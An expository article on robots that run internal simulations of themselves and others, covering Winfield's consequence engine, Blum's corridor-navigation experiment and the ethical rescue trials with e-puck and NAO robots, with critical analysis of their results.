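# Robots that simulate themselves and others in real time: experiments in machine ethics

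## What it means for a robot to simulate itself and others

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. It differs from engineering ethics, which concerns the duties of the people who design and sell the machines. Since 2014 a small group of researchers, most of them at or near the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, have built physical robots that run a computer simulation of themselves, their surroundings and the agents near them. Each robot tries out its possible actions in the simulation, compares the predicted results and only then moves. The researchers wanted to find out whether such a robot can foresee harm to someone else and act to prevent it.

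In *Robots with Internal Models*, the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) considered a robot crossing a floor with a dangerously deep hole ahead of it and a person walking towards the hole. The robot can move ahead to the left, straight ahead or ahead to the right, or it can stand still. Winfield gave each predicted outcome a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision at 4.

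| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

A robot that looked only after itself would go left or stop, and the person would fall. Only going right prevents this, because the robot then bumps into her before she reaches the hole. To make the robot choose that action, Winfield adds a single rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks among the actions that are safe for itself. If her danger differs from one action to another, the robot takes the action that is least dangerous for her. The rule doesn't weigh the robot's safety against the person's, so taken literally, it would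 send the robot into the hole to spare her a bruise. The rule is crude, but it is only a few lines of code and anyone could refine it. The hard part is predicting the outcome of each action for both the robot and the person before she reaches the hole.

### Internal models

To simulate itself and others, a robot needs an internal model, which is a representation of its own body, controller and surroundings that it uses to predict what an action would lead to. Control engineers have long used the same phrase for something narrower. They write equations for a machine, typically first-order linear differential equations, and design a controller that copes with a reasonably well-defined amount of uncertainty. The surroundings enter the equations only as disturbances that push the machine off course. Engineers can use equations like these to keep a robot's wheels turning at the right speed, but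 the equations don't represent a nearby hole or person.

Other robots model only their own bodies, including which parts they have, how the parts join, and how turning a motor changes the robot's posture. A body model helps a robot walk or cope with damage, but it doesn't include the robot's surroundings, such as a hole in the floor.

The Bristol robots use a full simulation that includes the robot, the floor, the walls, the hazards and everything that moves. Roboticists already use this kind of software to try out control programs before running them on hardware. The simulated robot runs a copy of the real robot's controller, so it reacts to a simulated obstacle as the real robot would react to a real one. To test an action, the program sets the simulation to match the current sensor readings, runs it forward for a fixed time, and records where the robot and everything else that moves ended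 up and whether anything collided. It then resets the simulation for the next candidate action and keeps the actions that turn out best, a method called generate and test. Winfield calls the module that does this and advises the robot's controller the consequence engine.

### Craik, Holland and Dennett

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed the idea in *The Nature of Explanation* as a hypothesis about human thought. An engineer who needs a bridge translates the problem into numbers or other symbols, reasons his way to further symbols, and translates the result back into a bridge, instead of building one bridge after another until one holds a train. Craik pointed out that machines could already do something similar. Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely follows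 the rise and fall of the water at a given place. A model in Craik's sense is any physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the moment. It is useful because it is cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing.

Craik then supposed that brains do the same. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world "and of its own possible actions within its head" can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. Including the organism's own actions is important because a model without them might predict that the person will fall, but it could not help a robot decide which way to turn.

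He also saw that any working model is an analogy, and must break down somewhere because it differs from what it imitates. Roboticists call this problem the reality gap, meaning the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the physical robots do. Adding detail to the simulation narrows the gap but slows the computation, so an accurate prediction may come too late to prevent a fall.

Half a century after Craik, John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, made internal models a defining feature of what he called complex adaptive systems, such as economies, immune systems and brains. In a 1992 essay that Winfield quotes, Holland wrote that an internal model allows a system to look ahead to the consequences of its actions "without actually committing itself to those actions". He used the term broadly enough that, according to *Adaptive Computation*, a survey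 of his legacy, even bacteria that swim up a chemical gradient have a tacit model. Evolution built that model, whereas explicit models form within a single lifetime. Psych Safety's *Complex Adaptive Systems*, a summary of the essay, retells his example of an oil shortage that raises prices because people expect it, even if it never happens. Similarly, a robot with a simulator will swerve if it predicts a fall, even if the prediction is wrong.

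In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) arranged creatures in an imaginary tower according to how they generate and test designs or actions. On the ground floor are Darwinian creatures, whose designs are tested by natural selection, with the failures dying. Skinnerian creatures try out actions one by one and repeat whatever worked, which is fine "so long as you are not killed by one of your early errors". Popperian creatures reject bad options internally before acting. They are named after Karl Popper, who said that such foresight "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". At the top, Gregorian creatures borrow tools that others have made, especially words. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield called his first robot with a consequence engine an artificial Popperian creature.

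Dennett required a Popperian creature's inner testing ground to hold a great deal of information about the outside world, with a non-miraculous explanation of how the information got in. In Winfield's robot, programmers wrote the physics and sensors supply the positions. The 2014 design includes no learning, so the robot fits awkwardly into Dennett's tower. In Winfield's own retelling, each floor is a subset of the one below, so a Popperian creature should be able to learn by trial and error, as a Skinnerian one does. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, asks whether a tower is the right picture. He calls a sequence tower-like only where the evolution of one capacity must, or at least always does, precede the evolution of another. The robot is not evidence of what happened in evolution, but it shows that a machine can test actions internally without trial-and-error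 learning.

### The first robots with self-models

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that inferred its own structure by relating its motor actions to its sensor readings. It modeled nothing outside its own body. Scientific American reported that it kept 15 rival models of itself. If a movement left the robot tilted to the left, it discarded the models that had not predicted the tilt and propagated the fitter ones, a process Bongard called a rough analogue of natural selection. When undamaged, the robot moved by throwing its body forward, somewhat like an inchworm. After Bongard severed one of its limbs, it hobbled forward instead.

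*Use Your Illusion* (Vaughan and Zuluaga, 2006) presented a mobile robot that rehearsed its tasks in a simulation of itself and its surroundings. The robot had no model of many of its own internal processes, so it could not search a map of everything it could do, but it could run the simulation and observe the outcome. Vaughan and Zuluaga recommended this approach for tasks with a high risk of robot "death", because a simulated death provides negative feedback safely. Winfield thinks this was perhaps the first proof of concept of a robot that uses a self-model to anticipate and avoid unsafe actions.

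Marques and Owen Holland supplied the general term "functional imagination" in 2009. They defined it as a mechanism by which an embodied agent simulates its own actions and their sensory consequences and gains some behavioural benefit from doing so (cited in Winfield, *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, 2018). An experimenter can test for this benefit by switching the simulation off and seeing whether the robot does worse. Theorists of the brain have proposed a similar mechanism in nervous systems. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* describes it as a circuit that receives a copy of each motor command and predicts the sensation that will follow. If the brain holds back the real command, the circuit still produces predicted sensations, or imagery, which the brain can use to choose between plans.

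Running these simulations takes time. As late as 2012, the internal model of the ECCE-Robot, a humanoid with human-like anatomy, ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation. At that rate, a robot needs about four seconds to simulate one second of each action it considers.

### Predicting somebody else

A person walking towards a hole is harder to simulate than the hole, because the robot has to guess what she will do next. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict one's own actions and those of others. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people do this. According to theory theory, people apply innate and learned rules about behaviour, such as that a person staring at a phone will keep walking. According to simulation theory, people use their own mental processes to simulate the other person's. An observer imagines having the walker's view of the floor and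 her errand, and predicts that she will do what he would do.

Winfield turned these accounts into two designs for an artificial theory of mind. In the hybrid design, the robot fully simulates itself but predicts other agents by a simple rule, usually a ballistic model, which assumes that they keep their current speed and direction unless an obstacle stops or turns them. In the pure design, the robot runs its whole consequence engine for other agents too, as if they were robots exactly like itself.

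The ballistic model needs little computation, but it fails when the other agent changes course of its own accord. Winfield defends it as a fair description of someone who isn't looking where she is going, and adds that people's models of strangers on a pavement can be very simple too. The pure design can handle an agent that looks ahead, but only if that agent resembles the robot. That assumption is safe for two identical machines but doubtful for a robot and a person, though Winfield cites an argument by Gray and Breazeal that a robot can reuse some of its own machinery to model a human because both are bodies that sense and act on the same physical world. In his 2018 classification, all the ethical-robot experiments use the hybrid design, so even the robots that "rescued" someone modelled the other agent as little more than a moving object. Only an experiment on imitation and an unbuilt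 proposal for story-telling robots use the pure design.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguishes computational simulation, such as a weather forecast, from replication, in which one mental process re-enacts another, and he considers only replication relevant to theory of mind. A ballistic forecast of a walker's path is clearly not replication. The robot's simulation of itself comes closer, because it runs a copy of the robot's actual controller. Winfield replies that computational simulation is of great interest for artificial theory of mind, whatever its role in the human kind. He has no principled preference for simulation theory over its rival and adopted it because he could build it. He also says he recognised only afterwards that his experiments had anything to do with theory of mind.

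In those experiments, a robot called a proxy human took the place of a person walking towards a real hole. The proxy typically has no internal model, only a simple routine for avoiding obstacles. Using a proxy keeps the trials safe and repeatable, but it also makes the "person" unusually easy to predict, because a robot programmed to drive straight ahead moves just as a ballistic model assumes.

### Consequences, duties and Asimov's laws

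Winfield once wrote that robots cannot be ethical. Two years later, in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he reported that he had completely changed his mind after much argument with his collaborator Michael Fisher, and that he now thought a "minimally ethical" robot possible. This fits the aim of Wallach and Allen, who in *Moral Machines* (2009) put aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and asked how to get artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. Winfield quotes them as saying that a system meant to minimise harm must register the possible harmful consequences of its actions and choose its actions accordingly.

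This is close to consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. A simulator suits these theories because each run produces outcomes, in the form of positions and collisions. An engineer assigns numbers to them, and the robot ranks its actions by those numbers. Theories of duty hold that some acts, such as keeping a promise or telling a lie, are required or forbidden regardless of their outcomes, while virtue ethics judges an act by the character behind it. The final positions of two bodies on a floor don't show whether a promise was made or what character lay behind an act. An engineer can still add duties as a list of prohibited actions; Winfield noted in 2014 that a "bad" action might simply be one that a safety standard does not allow. But then the moral content is in the list, and the simulation only helps to establish which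 actions fall under it.

The experimenters took their rules from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which appear in his collection *I, Robot* (1950). Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence as long as this does not conflict with the other two. Winfield found that his rule for the scene at the hole matched the First and Third Laws remarkably well, but the match is imperfect. When the robot goes right, it collides with the person to prevent the fall. The First Law forbids the collision but also requires the robot to prevent the fall. Asimov's wording does not settle this conflict, so the robot uses consequentialist reasoning and compares a 4 with a 10.

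Asimov's laws are practical as a specification for tests because there are only three, they have a fixed order of priority, and they concern things an experimenter can observe: whether the person came to harm, whether the robot obeyed, and whether it survived. They are thin as a moral code, with nothing about fairness, consent, or whom to save when the robot cannot save everyone, and many of Asimov's own stories are about how they misfire. Winfield wrote on Robohub in 2013 that a robot with a subset of Asimov's ethics probably wouldn't satisfy an ethicist or a moral philosopher. He thought it might increase its users' trust, but that is a claim about people, so experiments with a proxy human cannot test it.

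## A robot crossing a corridor among five others

To prevent harm to somebody else, a robot first has to predict where everyone will be several seconds from now. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) tested this ability in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* on a simpler problem, in which the robot looks after only itself as it travels from one end of a corridor to the other while five other robots wander about. The experiment comes from Christian Blum's 2015 doctoral thesis at Humboldt University in Berlin, and Winfield presented it before the 2018 paper in a set of lecture slides, *From robot swarms to ethical robots* (2015).

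Blum and his co-authors had in mind robots that work as museum guides and hospital porters. Designers usually make such robots safe by keeping them slow, adding lights and alarms, and fitting sensors that stop them near obstacles. Someone who doesn't notice the robot may still walk into it, so safety depends largely on the people around it. Blum and his colleagues wanted the robot to do more to prevent collisions. They did not present the result as an engineering solution, and said the five other robots could at best stand in for people absorbed in their phones.

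Blum and colleagues chose a narrow, crowded corridor because it makes prediction harder. In an open hall, a robot can often predict roughly where the others will go by extending their current paths in straight lines. In a corridor, another robot soon reaches a wall and turns, which they call a second-order interaction. Two of the others may also meet and deflect each other, perhaps into the path of the robot trying to get through, which they call a third-order interaction. A simulator that contains the walls and all the robots can predict both kinds of interaction, which a straight-line forecast misses.

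### From positions to a chosen action

All six robots were e-pucks, small wheeled robots with a top speed of about 0.1 metres per second and infrared sensors that detect obstacles a few centimetres away. One had a consequence engine. For each decision, this robot first got the position and heading of every robot from the object tracker. Blum and colleagues used a commercial motion-capture system as the tracker, with cameras around the arena and reflective markers on the robots.

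The engine then set a simulator called Stage to match these positions. The simulation has three parts. The robot model describes the bodies, sensors and motors, the world model is a virtual copy of the corridor, and the controller is an exact copy of the code that drives the real robots.

Each candidate action was to drive to one point on a grid covering the corridor while avoiding obstacles. The paper gives the grid as 6 by 3 points in one place and 6 by 5 in another, and Winfield's 2018 Robohub post, *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots*, gives the number of possible actions as 34. For each candidate, the simulator predicted the paths of the robot and the other robots.

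The action evaluator checked these paths only for closeness to other robots, ignoring walls. It classed an action as dangerous if any other robot came within 0.22 metres at any moment of the prediction, and as safe otherwise.

The safety logic then scores each action using both this danger assessment and the robot's task. Every grid point has a base value, which rises towards the far end of the corridor and falls slightly to either side of the direct route. If the evaluator has marked an action as dangerous, the safety logic subtracts a penalty, typically 100 times the highest base value of any action. For example, if the best point has a base value of 10 but the route to it is dangerous, its score is 10 − 1,000 = −990, and the robot heads instead for a safe point off to the side with a value of 2. Progress towards the goal can never outweigh a predicted danger, so it affects only the choice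 between equally safe actions.

Finally, action selection picked the candidate point with the highest score. The robot rarely drove all the way to that point, because half a second later it had new predictions and could change course. This let it follow a smooth path even though the candidate points lay on a coarse grid.

The consequence engine runs beside the robot's controller and only advises it. In his 2018 review of these experiments, Winfield compares the engine to a governor and notes that the robot can work normally without it. The controller repeats its loop ten times a second and the engine about twice, so the robot can swerve away from something close while the next simulations are running. The engine also has to be separate because the simulated robots run a copy of the controller. If the engine were part of the controller, each simulated robot would have to run its own simulations,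 and so on without end.

### Half a second to look ahead

The engine runs twice a second, so it has 0.5 seconds to simulate and score all the actions. Stage ran at about 600 times real time on the laptop that Blum and colleagues used, so it could simulate 0.5 × 600 = 300 seconds in each cycle. They wanted to look about 10 seconds ahead because an e-puck at full speed travels one metre in that time, which leaves enough room to avoid another robot. That allows 300 ÷ 10 = 30 actions per cycle, enough for a grid of 6 by 5 points.

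The budget is enough only because the engine assumes that the robot will stick to one action for the whole prediction. A real robot can change its action every half second. With nine options each time, there would be 9²⁰ possible sequences over 10 seconds, or about 12 billion billion. The engine ignores nearly all of these, so it can't plan to wait three seconds and then go through a gap. It can only discover a gap when one opens. Blum and colleagues left this problem unsolved and warned that their simple version would not scale well to robots with more complex behaviour.

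Blum and colleagues added two shortcuts. One is an attention area around the robot. The engine ignores grid points and robots outside it. The area is smaller behind the robot than in front, a shape they compare to the field of attention of prey animals. They set its size by trial and error in simulation. With this restriction, the real robot ran an average of 9.1 simulations per cycle. Even if each had covered 15 seconds, the longest prediction allowed, they would have used 137 of the 300 seconds available.

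The other shortcut is an adaptive horizon, which the engine sets separately for each action, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an action is safe, the engine simulates it 50% further ahead next time. If it is dangerous, the engine cuts the horizon by 20% and immediately runs the simulation again. Suppose a 10-second simulation predicts that another robot will come too close after 9 seconds. The engine repeats the simulation for only 8 seconds, so it no longer reaches the intrusion and counts the action as safe. The robot can then set off in that direction and deal with the problem later if it is still there.

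In a crowded corridor, almost any action eventually leads to a close encounter, so an engine that looked far enough ahead would mark every action as dangerous. Blum and colleagues say that the robot would then be effectively paralysed. By their own scoring rule, though, every action would carry the same penalty, so the robot would rank actions by base value and head for the goal as though it had predicted nothing. Either way, its predictions would no longer help it choose. Blum and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead give distant dangers a smaller penalty. They didn't need to do so themselves, because their computer could not look much further ahead than 10 seconds.

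### How far the simulation strayed from the robots

The reality gap also limits the horizon. To measure the gap, Blum and colleagues let six robots drive around the arena for 489 seconds, going straight and turning away from obstacles. Throughout the run, they used the simulator to predict the robots' paths over various lengths of time. Afterwards, they compared each prediction with the robot's actual path and divided the error by the length of that path.

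The error was large for very short predictions only because the calculation divided by a tiny distance. For longer predictions, the median error grew steadily with time. Blum and colleagues attributed most of this error to the motion-capture system, whose coordinates were misaligned with the arena by about 3 degrees. Over a wall 2.2 metres long, that misalignment moves each end by about 6 centimetres, so the simulated robots would have turned at slightly the wrong places. They expected the simulator's own inaccuracies to matter much less, although this test could not separate the two sources of error.

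The engine handles such errors by discarding its predictions every half second and starting again from the robots' latest positions. As two robots approach each other, it has to predict less far ahead, so its predictions get better.

Blum and colleagues tuned the simulated infrared sensors until the simulated robots turned as the real ones did, but with these settings the simulated robots occasionally got stuck on a wall or on each other. Real robots didn't, because small irregularities in their movements and measurements freed them. No setting gave both correct paths and robots that never got stuck.

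### What the engine achieved

In each run, the robot with the engine started at one end of a 2.2 by 1 metre arena and had to reach a point 2 metres away. The five others started at random positions and headings, each with its own fixed speed. For comparison, a purely reactive robot drove straight towards the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected an obstacle. Blum and colleagues ran both versions from the same starting positions, and swapped the six physical robots between roles so that one machine's quirks would not distort the results. They did this 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation. The table gives the averages.

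| Measure | Reactive, real | Engine, real | Reactive, simulated | Engine, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.05% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Run time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Simulations per cycle | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

"In danger" means that another robot was within 0.22 metres. It doesn't mean a collision, since the reactive robot's infrared sensors also kept it from hitting anything. The improvement is large and far too consistent to be chance. Because the measure is a share of the run time, it slightly favours a slower robot. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 4.9 seconds in danger per run for the real reactive robot and 0.65 seconds for the one with the engine. That is a fall of 87%, compared with 92% when measured as a share of run time.

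The drawback was a longer trip. Blum and colleagues summarise it as about 50% more time and 30% more distance, but the real robots took 61% more time and travelled 37% farther. Time rose more than distance because the robot sometimes stopped to let others pass.

The published figures don't support Winfield's statement in his 2018 review that the likelihood of another robot entering the safety zone "falls to zero", or the mean of zero he gives in his Robohub post. The mean was 2.05% on real robots, with a standard deviation of 3.45 percentage points, and it was above zero even in simulation. Given that spread, many runs may have had no intrusions, though some clearly did.

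With real robots, the share of time in danger was 2.05%, about six times the 0.35% in simulation. This gives a rough idea of the reality gap's effect, because in the purely simulated runs the engine used the same simulator that moved the robots, so its model of how they would behave was exactly right. The simulated reactive robot closely matched the real one in distance and danger, but it took 25.3 seconds to cover the distance that the real one covered in 19.6. That is a sizeable error for such a simple task, though Blum and colleagues call the match between simulation and reality remarkably close.

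The engine's measured benefit also depends on the 0.22-metre safety distance. The reactive robot's danger rises almost in proportion to this distance, because more robots pass within a larger circle around it. With the engine, danger stays low until the circle no longer fits between the other robots, then rises abruptly. In a preliminary study, Blum and colleagues found that 0.2 metres was just below this threshold, which means their test was close to the point where the engine's advantage should be greatest. A smaller circle would have made the reactive robot look better.

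A more serious problem is that the two robots had different information. The engine received the exact position of every nearby robot from the motion-capture system. The reactive robot relied on infrared sensors with a range of less than 0.22 metres, so it could not detect that another robot had entered the zone. Some of the improvement may come from detecting robots from further away rather than from simulation. A fairer comparison would use a reactive robot that received the same positions and simply steered away from the nearest robot.

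Motion capture also tracked the other robots for the engine, whereas any robot in a hospital would have to track people itself. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that doing this with an onboard camera takes a lot of computation, which would compete with the simulations for the same processor. The engine also had the other robots' actual code, which has no equivalent for pedestrians. Blum and colleagues defend the simplification by citing research in which simple rules describe people on a pavement or in a panicking crowd fairly well, and they suggest that later robots should learn their models of people.

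In simulation, robots got stuck in 10–20% of the runs in which a robot used the engine, and Blum and colleagues left these runs out of the analysis. They say this does not affect its statistical validity, but that is true only if getting stuck was unrelated to how crowded or dangerous a run was. The real-robot results don't have this problem.

Only one robot in the corridor ran the engine. Two that meet head-on can both step to the same side, as people sometimes do.

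### Cheaper ways to predict

Blum and colleagues did not compare the engine with any other robot that predicts. Robot engineers have simpler ways to avoid moving obstacles. With velocity obstacles, a robot rules out every speed and direction that would cause a collision if the others kept their current course and speed, then picks the best of what remains. A popular version called ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance) assumes that both parties will make room. In model predictive control, a robot computes the best course for the next few seconds, carries out only the first step, then recomputes. The simplest controllers of this type assume that people will continue at constant velocity.

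The consequence engine closely resembles model predictive control. *Winding Through* (Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that compares 10 candidate paths, about as many as the engine, but looks only one second ahead and repeats the process ten times a second. The main difference is that the engine predicts other robots by simulating them turning at walls and avoiding each other, while this controller extends each person's current motion in a straight line.

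In simulated trials with three people who moved according to ORCA, the basic form of this controller did no better than a robot that used ORCA. It kept an average minimum distance of 0.64 metres from the people, against 0.67 for ORCA, and took longer to arrive. The distance rose to 0.74 metres when Mavrogiannis and colleagues added ORCA-style swerving to the robot's candidate paths, and to 0.83 when they also rewarded the robot for passing people without switching sides. In every version, the people's predicted paths were straight lines.

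This is encouraging for one part of the Bristol design, since the consequence engine also simulates the robot's own avoidance behaviour by running a copy of its controller. But when the candidate paths came from a learned avoidance program instead of ORCA, the minimum distance stayed at 0.64 metres until the reward for passing was added.

Better forecasts of other people do not necessarily make a robot safer. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, tested two predictors with the same controller on a real robot that moved among people in a laboratory. One assumed that people move at constant velocity, and the other was a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians. When people walked cooperatively, the network's average error was 0.26 metres, against 0.39 for constant velocity. Yet the robot was not significantly safer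 or faster with the network, whether people cooperated, ignored the robot or suddenly turned back. With 10 to 20 trials per method in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the network's errors were still too large for such a tight space. They add that its forecasts were based on a certain path for the robot, and were less reliable when the controller chose a different one.

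Learned prediction did better in a more recent test. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Aslam, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) tried a small neural network on a delivery robot. With one pedestrian, the robot's minimum distance was 0.50 metres using the network and 0.31 using constant velocity, and it arrived sooner with the network. With three pedestrians, the distances were 0.26 and 0.19 metres, but the robot took 14% longer with the network. There were only 20 runs in total, so each average comes from three or four.

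Neither of these comparisons isolates a simulator's main strength, predicting how everyone will react to everyone else. Samavi, Lem and colleagues (2025) provide the most relevant evidence in *SICNav-Diffusion*. In their planner, the predicted people adjust their paths to the robot's plan, and the robot takes those adjustments into account as it plans. They tested it in 500 simulated scenarios with three people in a corridor 1.75 metres wide. A controller with the same goals and constraints, but with constant-velocity forecasts that ignored the robot, had a collision frequency of 0.018 per second. Four versions that modelled the interaction had frequencies between 0.005 and 0.007, and a classical reactive method had a frequency of 0.032.

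One of those four versions used no learned prediction and instead guessed each person's destination from their current velocity. It had the lowest collision frequency of all, so the gain in safety seems to come from modelling the interaction. Learned prediction mainly saved time. The best learned version crossed in 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 8.9 for the simple one.

That supports the idea behind the consequence engine, since its simulated robots also react to one another. But the evidence has the same weakness as the corridor experiment, because the planner assumes that people follow ORCA and the simulated people did, although the planner was not given their individual settings. Samavi and colleagues also made 240 runs with real people, but these compared only the four interactive versions, so they don't show whether modelling the interaction prevents collisions outside a simulator.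 Their planner also didn't need a full simulation of the kind Blum used. It looked 2 seconds ahead and updated its plan ten times a second on a powerful laptop. None of these navigation studies included the consequence engine itself, so they don't measure what its longer and more detailed simulations add.

The runs with real people also showed that the distance a robot keeps can be a misleading measure of its safety. With two or three people in the room, the simple version spent the least time within 0.45 metres of anyone, partly because it drove towards people, who then moved out of its way and took longer routes. Blum's danger measure has the same problem, because it records how often another robot came within 0.22 metres of the one with the engine, but not how far the other five had to swerve.

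## A robot that leaves its path to rescue another

The robot in the corridor protected only itself, but Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, had already used the same kind of engine to protect another robot. They recreated Winfield's scene at the hole with small wheeled robots, and one robot left its path every time to keep another out of danger. When two robots were in danger at once, it often rescued neither.

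### Applying the rescue rule

The table adds two columns to Winfield's danger scores, to compare a robot that protects only itself with one that follows his rescue rule.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Kept by a self-protecting robot | Kept by the rescue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | No | No |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | No | Yes |
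| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Yes | No |

The person's scores for the robot's four actions are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because these scores differ, the rule keeps only the action with the lowest score, ahead right. The robot therefore risks a collision, although standing still would have given it a score of 0.

When her scores differ, the rule ignores the robot's own danger, so if two actions protected her equally well and one of them sent the robot into the hole, the rule would keep both. If she is going to fall whatever the robot does, all her scores are 10. The rule counts this as "equally safe", and the robot continues with its own task.

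### What the physical robot ran

Winfield and his co-authors called their rescuer A, after Asimov, and the proxy human H. Both were e-pucks, the robots later used in the corridor. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The program gave A the hole's position, and motion-capture cameras tracked the robots. H had no information about the hole. It drove straight ahead at about 7 centimetres per second and turned away from anything its infrared sensors detected. A could reach about 10 centimetres per second, fast enough to cut H off.

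A had 30 actions to choose from, rather than four. Winfield and colleagues laid a 6 by 5 grid of points over a one-metre square around the hole and the goal, and each action was to drive to one of these points, some of which were inside the hole. Every half second, the engine simulated each action 10 seconds into the future.

The engine scored them with potential functions, which are formulas that give every point on the floor a value. One function gave higher values to points nearer the goal. A second, stronger function applied only when the simulation showed another robot in danger, and it favoured points that would bring A towards that robot. The engine added the two values at each grid point and then took account of the danger it had predicted for every robot.

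*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes A as scoring each action with a weighted sum that combined A's closeness to the goal, any danger to A, any danger to a proxy human, and A's closeness to the proxy humans. A took the action with the highest total. Unlike the if-then rule, a weighted sum can let progress towards the goal make up for harm to the person. But if the weights on danger are heavy enough, the sum produces the same choices as the rule, and according to Dennis and colleagues, the weights in the experiment were heavy enough.

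Winfield and colleagues say that the extra pull towards a robot in danger was not strictly necessary but made A react much faster. The pull also makes the rescues harder to interpret, because it would tend to bring A into the other robot's path whether or not A had predicted that this would help.

The physical robot also never faced the trade-off in the table, where it accepts an outcome scored 4 to prevent one scored 10. Its scores included no penalty for getting close to another robot, because the infrared sensors already prevented collisions. Robot A rescued H by coming near enough to make H swerve. Someone looking at a phone might not swerve, and then the robot would have to bump into her or fail to rescue her.

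In Elektor Magazine's *ethical robots and robot ethics*, a journalist doubted that the method would work outside the arena, since nobody can program a response to every situation. Winfield replied that his team had hard-coded only how the robot chooses among alternatives, and that the simulation dealt with the particular situation. This is an advantage over a list of responses, but in 2014 the team had also programmed the simulated world in advance, so A could not have responded to a second hole or a moved wall.

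### One robot in danger, then two

In the first trial, A was alone. Winfield and colleagues chose its start and goal so that heading for the goal would have taken it straight into the hole. The engine penalised the actions that led there, and A went round the hole in every run.

In the second trial, H started pointing directly at the hole. In a typical run, A set off towards its goal as before. Four seconds in, the engine predicted that H would fall, and A turned to intercept it. At 5.6 seconds A got in H's way, and H veered off. A then returned to its route and reached the goal at 14.8 seconds. A intercepted H in every run, although Winfield and colleagues don't give the number of runs.

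The experiment shows that the whole system works on real robots, but it doesn't show how much the simulation contributes. H drove in a nearly straight line towards a hole whose position A already had. A much simpler program could have extended that line, found that it crossed the hole and steered A into H's way. Winfield and colleagues did not test such a program.

Winfield recalls in his 2014 blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* that he and his colleagues had started writing up these two trials when they decided they needed more than "we built it and it works just fine". So they added a second proxy human, H2. Both proxies started the same distance from the hole, facing it, so that A would detect the danger to each at about the same time.

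Over 33 runs, A rescued one proxy in 16 and both in 3 (9%), so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs. In the other 14 (about 42%), both proxies reached the hole. With so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 59%.

Altogether, A saved 22 of the 66 proxies. Winfield says A clearly had time to rescue one proxy in the runs where it rescued neither. If so, a robot that picked either proxy at the start and kept going toward it would have saved at least 33.

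### Why the robot dithered

Winfield found the explanation on the videos, which showed A starting towards one proxy, turning almost at once towards the other, and losing the time it needed to reach either. In one failed run, the engine had detected danger to both by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds A had run out of time. In between, the engine made nine or ten new decisions, and A could have driven nearly half a metre.

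The two rescues scored almost the same because the proxies were equally far from the hole. A tiny change in the measured positions could therefore give rescuing H the higher score in one cycle and rescuing H2 the higher score in the next. The scoring that Winfield and colleagues describe does not reward A for finishing a rescue it has begun, and A keeps no record of its last choice. In their slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) attribute the indecision to the robot being "in effect, memoryless".

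This lack of memory also makes the single rescue reliable. H never drives in a perfectly straight line, but the engine corrects its errors by starting afresh every half second, as it did in the corridor. The experimenters couldn't simply stop it from doing this, because A would then have driven towards the place where it first predicted it would meet H.

The engine's predictions about A were wrong too. As in the corridor, it simulated each action as though the robot would stick to it for the full 10 seconds. When it tested driving towards H or H2, it could correctly predict that A would arrive in time if it kept going. But A didn't keep going, because the engine soon chose a different action. The simulation didn't include the engine, so it couldn't predict A's changes of course.

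Winfield and colleagues attribute A's rescues to noise. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one proxy first. By the time it detected danger to the other, A might already have completed a rescue. In the three double rescues, A saved the first proxy quickly enough to reach the second.

Winfield later reported the same behaviour in small humanoid NAO robots. The rescuer started midway between two danger zones and slightly in front of them, while two proxies approached, each heading for a different zone. In three of five trials, the rescuer first moved towards one proxy and then switched to the other. It could make a new choice about once a second, and Winfield called it "pathologically indecisive". A rescuer that switches may still succeed, and Winfield doesn't say how many rescues succeeded in these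 trials.

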